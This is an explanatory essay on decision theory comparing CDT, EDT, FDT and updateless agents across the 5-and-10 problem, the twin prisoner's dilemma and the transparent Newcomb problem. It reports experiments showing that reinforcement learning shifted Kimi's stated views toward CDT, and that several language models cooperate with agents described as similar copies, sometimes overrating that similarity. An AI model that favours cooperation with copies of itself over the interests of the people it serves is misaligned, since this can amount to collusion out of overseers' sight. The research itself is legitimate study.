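The algorithm improves how well the model does against a fixed opponent, and the trained model would do better than the original against any such opponent. The average reward falls because every copy changes along with the model, which the algorithm doesn't take into account. This answers another reader's objection that an algorithm that lowers the average reward must be broken. Bell and colleagues proved that value-based learners can settle only on defecting in the twin dilemma. Kimi's training adjusts the probabilities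 of answers directly instead of estimating the value of each act, but it also pushes the model toward defecting.

Developers could change this by rewarding each player for the pair's total payoff, which is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does and 0 when neither does. They could also have the twins share their random draws. A comment on the Redwood Research blog points out that twins trained this way would always make the same choice, and so would not learn to behave as CDT recommends.

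### What changed in Kimi's answers

Since theory already predicted that Kimi would learn to defect, the more interesting question is whether its stated views would change as well.

The researchers asked Kimi for its favourite decision theory and collected 1,000 samples. After training, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. Its answers to 24 of the 130 attitude questions in DTBench changed from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and 2 changed the other way. One more changed from an answer that neither theory supports to one that CDT supports. Of the 24 questions where Kimi switched from EDT to CDT, only 3 were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were about a coordination game called the stag hunt, and three were abstract.

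The predictor questions are more similar to the training than they look, because defecting against a twin closely resembles taking both boxes. The three abstract questions are better evidence that the effect spreads beyond similar games, but the answers to two abstract questions shifted in the opposite direction. Kimi also named CDT more often when asked an open question about the correct theory, which is stronger evidence that the effect spreads.

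Kimi still answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly after training. Its accuracy fell only very slightly, and the decline was hard to distinguish from sampling noise. The training therefore changed which theory Kimi endorsed much more than its ability to work out what each theory recommends.

Kimi's answers after training also depended heavily on wording. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. When the researchers instead asked whether LessWrong, where much of the work on FDT began, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Most people on LessWrong favour cooperating, so the two sets of answers after training are hard to reconcile. Kimi's written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong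 led it to persuade itself that cooperating is rational.

The researchers describe their result as a first demonstration that such an effect is possible. They designed a very simple environment to produce it with little compute. Companies are unlikely to train their models on prompts that copy the twin dilemma so closely. In more general multi-agent training, the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and noisier, though the training may also run for far more than 70 steps. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect in commercial models and think later training might easily reverse it.

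Some prompts also raised the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 10. If the other payoffs stayed the same, an EDT agent would cooperate only if its twin matched its choice with probability above 11/12, instead of 3/4. Defection in these prompts is therefore even weaker evidence of CDT.

More capable models tend to favour CDT less, which is puzzling if ordinary training pushes models towards it. One of DTBench's developers thought this was probably because AI companies do not yet do much multi-agent training of the relevant kind. Companies that do such training may also reward a whole team for finishing a task, which would encourage cooperation between copies.

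### Telling a model how similar its partner is

In the Kimi prompts, the other player was always an exact copy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, from August 2026, tested how models respond to different degrees of similarity. The researchers gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma in which each payoff was 1 more than in the earlier twin dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points and said that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, with ten samples for each value.

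When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, they behaved very differently from one another:

| Model | Cooperation as the score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from never to always, and was complete by a score between 60% and 80% |
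| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Stayed at zero |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The researchers model the score as the probability that the other player would change its choice in the same way as the agent. Cooperating then earns more points on average when the score is above 50%, the same threshold as for Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents. When the researchers added 3 points to what each player receives if the other cooperates, the threshold fell to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma adjusted roughly as predicted, and cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10% to 30%.

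The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest rather than kindness. At high similarity scores, up to 96% of a model's answers used the superrational argument that similar players will choose alike, while few showed concern for the players' joint welfare. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, and defected even at 100% similarity.

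Other results suggest that the models were responding partly to the word "similar". Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but described it as unavailable. In another test, the researchers told five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, so it could not help predict the other agent's choice. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored this score, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%.

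The researchers then replaced the invented similarity scores with measured ones. The same five models answered questions from four benchmarks and played each other after learning how similar their answers were. Each player earned 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation. The average payoff was 1.73 when the scores were based on a set of moral dilemmas and 1.02 when they were based on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models' answers often differed.

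In another version, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged for itself how similar they were. The average payoff for Humanity's Last Exam rose to 1.62, because the models rated one another as much more similar than their answers were. A model that overestimates similarity will cooperate with partners that don't tend to match its choice, and a partner that knows this can exploit it.

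Being the same model may matter less for cooperation than reasoning in the same way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* cites a 2026 experiment in which Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on this expectation, not on whether the players were the same model. This result fits EDT and FDT better than it fits loyalty to one's own kind, because under both theories a shared name is not in itself a reason to cooperate.

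In most of these tests, the model read about another agent and gave an answer that had no further consequences. There was no actual copy whose choice would affect the payoff. Kimi's training was closer to a real instance of the dilemma, because the other 15 answers came from the same model and the payoffs changed its weights. But Kimi's prompts did not include how training would use those payoffs, so it also had to choose based on a description.

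### A real predictor for a language model

Neither experiment tests the transparent Newcomb problem, which is unusually easy to set up with a language model. A developer could write a prompt in which the second box visibly contains the million, and run the model on it a hundred times. If the model took only that box in 90 runs, the developer would fill the box with probability 0.9, then show the model the version of the prompt that matches, with the box either full or empty.

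The predictor's trial runs and the real choice would use the same text, like the two uses of A(full) in the world program. So Omega would not have the problem it has on lemonhope's ring, where a copy could tell fake money from real. The model also could not tell from the prompt whether it was in a trial run, so a CDT agent might take one box in case its choice determined what a later run would find.

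Readers of the Kimi experiment suggested similarly training models on Parfit's hitchhiker. One predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would again increase sympathy for CDT, because once the hitchhiker reaches the city, refusing to pay scores higher than paying, and each answer barely affects the driver's forecast.

Another proposed evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to a model's weights and keeps those that lead to higher rewards. A change that makes the model more likely to pay also makes the driver more likely to rescue it, so this method would compare policies and should favour paying. A model trained this way would therefore learn to act like an updateless agent rather than an EDT agent. The discussion reports no test of either prediction.

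## What the three dilemmas share, where they differ and whether they are a fair test

The table below shows what four kinds of agent do in each dilemma. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on how one formalizes the theory.

| | 5-and-10 problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $10 | defect | both boxes |
| EDT | $10* | cooperate* | both boxes* |
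| FDT | $10* | cooperate* | one box* |
| Oracle agent with the chicken rule | $10 | cooperate | one box* |
| Do people agree on the correct answer? | yes | no | no |

CDT's answers need no asterisk as long as someone has marked the agent's act in its causal model.

EDT's answers assume that the agent gives each act a nonzero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's observation that an EDT agent with extreme beliefs about its own choice can end up doing anything. If it is certain that it will defect, it can't calculate an expected value for cooperating, so it defects. They also mention refinements of EDT, such as Richard Jeffrey's ratification procedure, under which an agent takes both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. If Lewis was right that the twin dilemma is the same problem, such an agent would also defect against its twin.

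FDT's answers assume that the agent has been told what depends on its decision function. Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that cooperates, which is an ordinary possibility because such agents could exist. Whether the twin also cooperates under that supposition depends on whether the agent holds fixed that the two share a program.

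The oracle agent's last entry is for a version that searches for proofs about policies. Slepnev's version takes no input, but Benson-Tilsen notes that Wei Dai's original updateless decision theory chose between policies. The agent can prove that taking one box on seeing the million yields $1,000,000 and that always taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one. If it instead added "the second box is full" to its axioms and compared acts, it could prove from the text of U() that it takes one box, and the chicken rule would then make it take both. It would also take both in the predictor's run, so it would never see the million.

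### Failing one dilemma and passing the others

Here, an agent "fails" a dilemma if it earns less than another choice or policy would have earned. Causal decision theorists deny that defecting and taking both boxes are mistakes, but this definition makes the dilemmas easy to compare. Each agent in the next table fails exactly one of the three dilemmas.

| | 5-and-10 problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Transparent Newcomb problem |
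|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-searching agent with a default | **$5** | cooperate | one box |
| Updateless CDT | $10 | **defect** | one box |
| EDT | $10 | cooperate | **both boxes** |

The agent in the top row has no chicken rule. By default it takes the $10, defects and takes both boxes, but it switches if it proves that the alternative is better. With a long enough search, it finds such a proof in all three dilemmas. The proofs for cooperating and for taking one box are genuine, but the proof for taking the $5 is spurious. The other two rows follow from the comparison by MacDermott and colleagues. So failing one dilemma does not imply failing either of the others.

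All three agents need to know what would happen if they acted differently, but they go wrong in different ways. The proof-searching agent assigns a senseless value to the bill it leaves behind. The updateless CDT agent does not treat its policy as affecting its twin's act. The EDT agent has already used its observation to rule out the empty box, even though a policy of taking both boxes usually leads to an empty box.

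Demski and Garrabrant describe the 5-and-10 problem as cutting one agent-shaped piece out of the world, and problems like Newcomb's as deciding what to do when there are several such pieces. Philosophers writing about Newcomb's problem have mostly assumed that the first task is easy. Asked about an EDT agent that is certain to take both boxes, Lewis replied that a person who is still deliberating is not yet sure what he will do. That is reasonable for a person, but a program that can read its own code may be able to prove what it will do before it has finished deciding.

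### What makes a problem fair

Someone can always design a problem that a given theory fails, so we can learn from a theory's failure only if we know that the problem wasn't simply built to defeat it.

Benson-Tilsen calls a world behavioral if its payoff depends only on the agent's act. Write A(U) for the act of agent A in world U, and U(A) for the payoff. Then for any two agents A and B:

if A(U) = B(U), then U(A) = U(B)

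Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. This excludes problems in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, or to anyone who would take both boxes in some other problem.

The 5-and-10 problem passes both tests. The twin dilemma also passes, provided the second player is always a copy of whichever agent we are testing. If the second player is instead always a copy of one particular FDT agent, the payoff still depends only on the act, since the copy cooperates with whoever it faces. But a CDT agent then gets 2 by defecting, while the FDT agent recognises its twin, cooperates and gets 1.

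Yudkowsky and Soares consider a harsher game of this kind, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, but other agents can win. They think this is unfair to the FDT agent, and that a proper comparison would have a CDT agent play against a copy of itself. They admit that nobody has a general way to translate one game into the other, so their notion of fairness remains informal.

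Fallenstein separated two standards for judging an agent, which give different results here. One is whether another agent in its place would earn more. The other is whether this agent would have earned more by returning something else. The FDT agent does badly by the first standard, but by the second it made no mistake, because a different output would have changed its copy's output as well.

The transparent Newcomb problem fails Benson-Tilsen's test if we count only the act the agent performs. With a perfect predictor, an agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. The rebel, which does the opposite of the apparent forecast, finds the second box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing, even though it has performed the same act. The problem is fair only if "behaviour" includes what the agent would have done on seeing something else, and a critic may reasonably object to agents being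 paid for that.

Another complaint is that the predictors are impossible. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal quotes, doubted that any proposed real-life case is a genuine Newcomb problem and asked for one described in full. Neal answers by working out how a predictor of people could be accurate. The challenge is easier to meet for programs, since a predictor can run the agent.

### Payoffs that depend on proofs

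In Fallenstein's variant of the 5-and-10 problem, taking the smaller bill always pays 5. Taking the larger bill pays 10, unless Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays 0.

In the 5-and-10 problem, a program that just takes the larger bill gets $10, but modal UDT, an agent written in provability logic, takes the $5 if it reasons in Peano arithmetic.

1. Suppose that X is provable, and that the agent takes the $10.
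2. The agent can always prove that the $5 pays 5. It therefore takes the $10 only if it has proved that doing so pays at least 5.
3. This conflicts with X, so it is provable that the agent does not take the $10.
4. The penalty applies, and the agent gets 0.
5. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

This problem is behavioral in Benson-Tilsen's sense, although it looks clearly unfair because its rule mentions proofs about the agent. A sound system never proves that an agent won't take a bill that it does take, so no agent ever incurs the penalty, and every agent that takes the $10 gets 10. The problem does violate a separate assumption of his theorem, that the agent's proof system can prove the true payoff of each act. Stronger axioms would let the agent solve this version, but someone could write a matching version for those axioms.

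### An agent that can simulate its predictor

In another disputed case, a Newcomb problem from Drescher, the agent has more computing power than its predictor. The predictor forecasts from a general understanding of how the agent reasons. The agent can fully simulate the predictor, so it works out the forecast, treats it as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty. A weaker agent that could not run the simulation, and predictably took one box, would get the million.

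*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, a discussion on LessWrong, traces the case to a bargaining game. Two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. One player is a human and the other is an updateless agent that can simulate him. The human reasons that the agent will foresee whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

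The person who started the discussion doubted that the predictor case was fair, because the predictor can forecast only agents below a certain complexity, so the outcome depends on the agent's algorithm as well as its decision. One participant had defined three formal classes of fair problems, including programs with a halting oracle, and could not fit the case into any of them. Another replied that it looks fair if the agent faces it many times and the predictor is a logical inductor. Such a predictor eventually learns any stable pattern of behaviour, whatever source code produces it.

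The difficulty already arises in a single round, because by simulating the predictor, the agent has in effect made the second box transparent. The repeated version therefore seems to me the wrong place to look for it.

 It then faces the problem that an updateless agent solves by choosing its policy before it looks.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2017) describes an agent that does this. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses those early beliefs to pick a policy, which says how to act on the beliefs the inductor will reach after a much longer run. If the agent picks its policy early enough, it does not yet know the forecast, and the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent picked. The agent therefore does best with a policy of taking one box.

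The same agent learns to take the $10 because it explores, but it fails at Troll Bridge. Demski calls the method a dirty trick. The method doesn't determine when the agent should choose. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs are chaotic, and if it chooses too late, it already knows what it should have ignored.

### Winnings as evidence

The argument from winnings is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem foreseeably end up richer than people who take both. A theory of rational choice should help its followers get what they want, so a theory that recommends taking both boxes is wrong.

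Lewis argued that the predictor reserves the riches for the irrational, and Joyce defends CDT in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that some problems do reward bad theories. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does well if a predictor pays people for following it, but nobody would adopt it for that reason.

They give two reasons why Newcomb's problem is different. First, we know from other problems that the alphabetical rule is bad, but whether taking one box is rational is still in dispute, so calling it irrational assumes the answer. Second, Newcomb's predictor gives the million to any agent that predictably takes one box, however the agent reaches that decision.

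*Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between two players whose predictor is right 90% of the time. Erica has taken one box and asks Chloe why she isn't rich. Chloe answers that the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. She then reminds Erica of an earlier game with transparent boxes. That game is awkward for followers of EDT, who would need the same excuse there.

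Chloe's excuse does not work in the 5-and-10 problem. An agent that took the $5 had the $10 in front of it, just like every agent that did better. This helps explain why the answer is undisputed. In the other two dilemmas, the winners faced a cooperating twin or a full box, and the losers did not. Lewis called the disagreement "a standoff".

### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander proposes scoring a theory by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made a whole population follow it, perhaps through education.

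In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let p be the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes if everyone follows CDT, and r the same probability if everyone follows EDT. With a predictor accurate enough that EDT recommends one box, the scores are:

- CDT: x + z(1 − p).
- EDT: z(1 − r).

CDT scores higher if p − r is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor reads body language or brain activity, and p is 0.99 while r is 0.01, CDT scores $11,000 and EDT scores $990,000. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, teaching people a new theory changes none of these, so p equals r and CDT scores $1,000 more than EDT.

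We can't tell which case we are in from the predictor's past accuracy. If education had influenced both the theories people hold and the forecasts, the predictor could have an excellent record even though changing someone's theory would not change the forecast. The measure is useful because it distinguishes these cases, which a figure like "99% accurate" does not.

It does not settle the dispute, because a causal decision theorist can give it the same reply as they can give to Greene's comparison between followers of different theories. Sjölander also assumes in the model that agents act independently of each other, and leaves interactions such as the twin dilemma to later work.

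### Two problems that the three dilemmas do not cover

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind gets a million. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays gets nothing in return. A predictor tosses a coin, and the agent loses. The predictor asks for a payment and explains that if the agent had won, the predictor would have given it a larger prize, provided the predictor expected it to pay after losing.

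Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoffs make it best for him to state his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

- If Alice shows low cards, she loses nothing when the card is low. When it is high, hiding it gives her away, so p is 1 and she loses $1. Her average loss is 50 cents.
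- If she never shows her card, p is always 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents.

Now suppose Alice has drawn a low card and will play only once. Showing it costs nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents, so CDT and EDT recommend showing it. An updateless Alice hides it, even though doing so benefits her only in a world where she drew a high card. Someone could accept one-boxing with transparent boxes and still reject hiding the card.

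Death in Damascus, described earlier as a problem for learning agents, tests whether a theory gives a stable answer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly where you will be, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. FDT recommends staying, because you will die either way and staying saves you the $1,000.

A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice. If q is its probability that Death will be in Damascus, it calculates:

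- Stay: 1,000,000(1 − q).
- Flee: 1,000,000q − 1,000.

Fleeing looks better when the agent expects to stay (q close to 1), and staying looks better when it expects to flee (q close to 0). The two options look equally good at q = 0.5005. Joyce recommends settling there, which leaves the agent fleeing about half the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the agent a random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so using it would give a real 50% chance of survival. The agent declines because it already values each city as if it had about that chance without the coin. None of the three dilemmas could reveal this behaviour, because in each of them CDT's recommendation is the same whatever the agent expects itself to do.

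### Programs that know the answers

A program could pass all three dilemmas by storing the three answers, so lemonhope wanted one agent to face many worlds, including unseen ones.

Benson-Tilsen's result about search orders meets a standard of this kind on a small scale, since a reliable order has to work no matter which act yields which payoff. Demski's policy-selecting agent also uses one rule for many problems. A commenter suggested that the agent could look for muggings and weak predictors at the start and decide then how to treat them. Demski replied that its earliest beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise them.

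Even a small set of unseen worlds can catch a program that has memorised the answers, if some of them resemble the dilemmas but differ in the detail that matters:

| Dilemma | Changed world | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5-and-10 problem | U() pays 10 if A() = 5, and 5 if A() = 10 | return 5 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | The other program always defects | defect |
| Transparent Newcomb problem | A coin toss decides whether the second box is full | take both boxes |

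CDT, EDT and FDT agree about all three changed worlds but disagree about two of the originals. A CDT agent can therefore get every changed world right without noticing a copy or a predictor. An agent that cooperates with its twin and defects against the other program must have detected the difference between them, and a test needs both worlds to show that the agent can do this.
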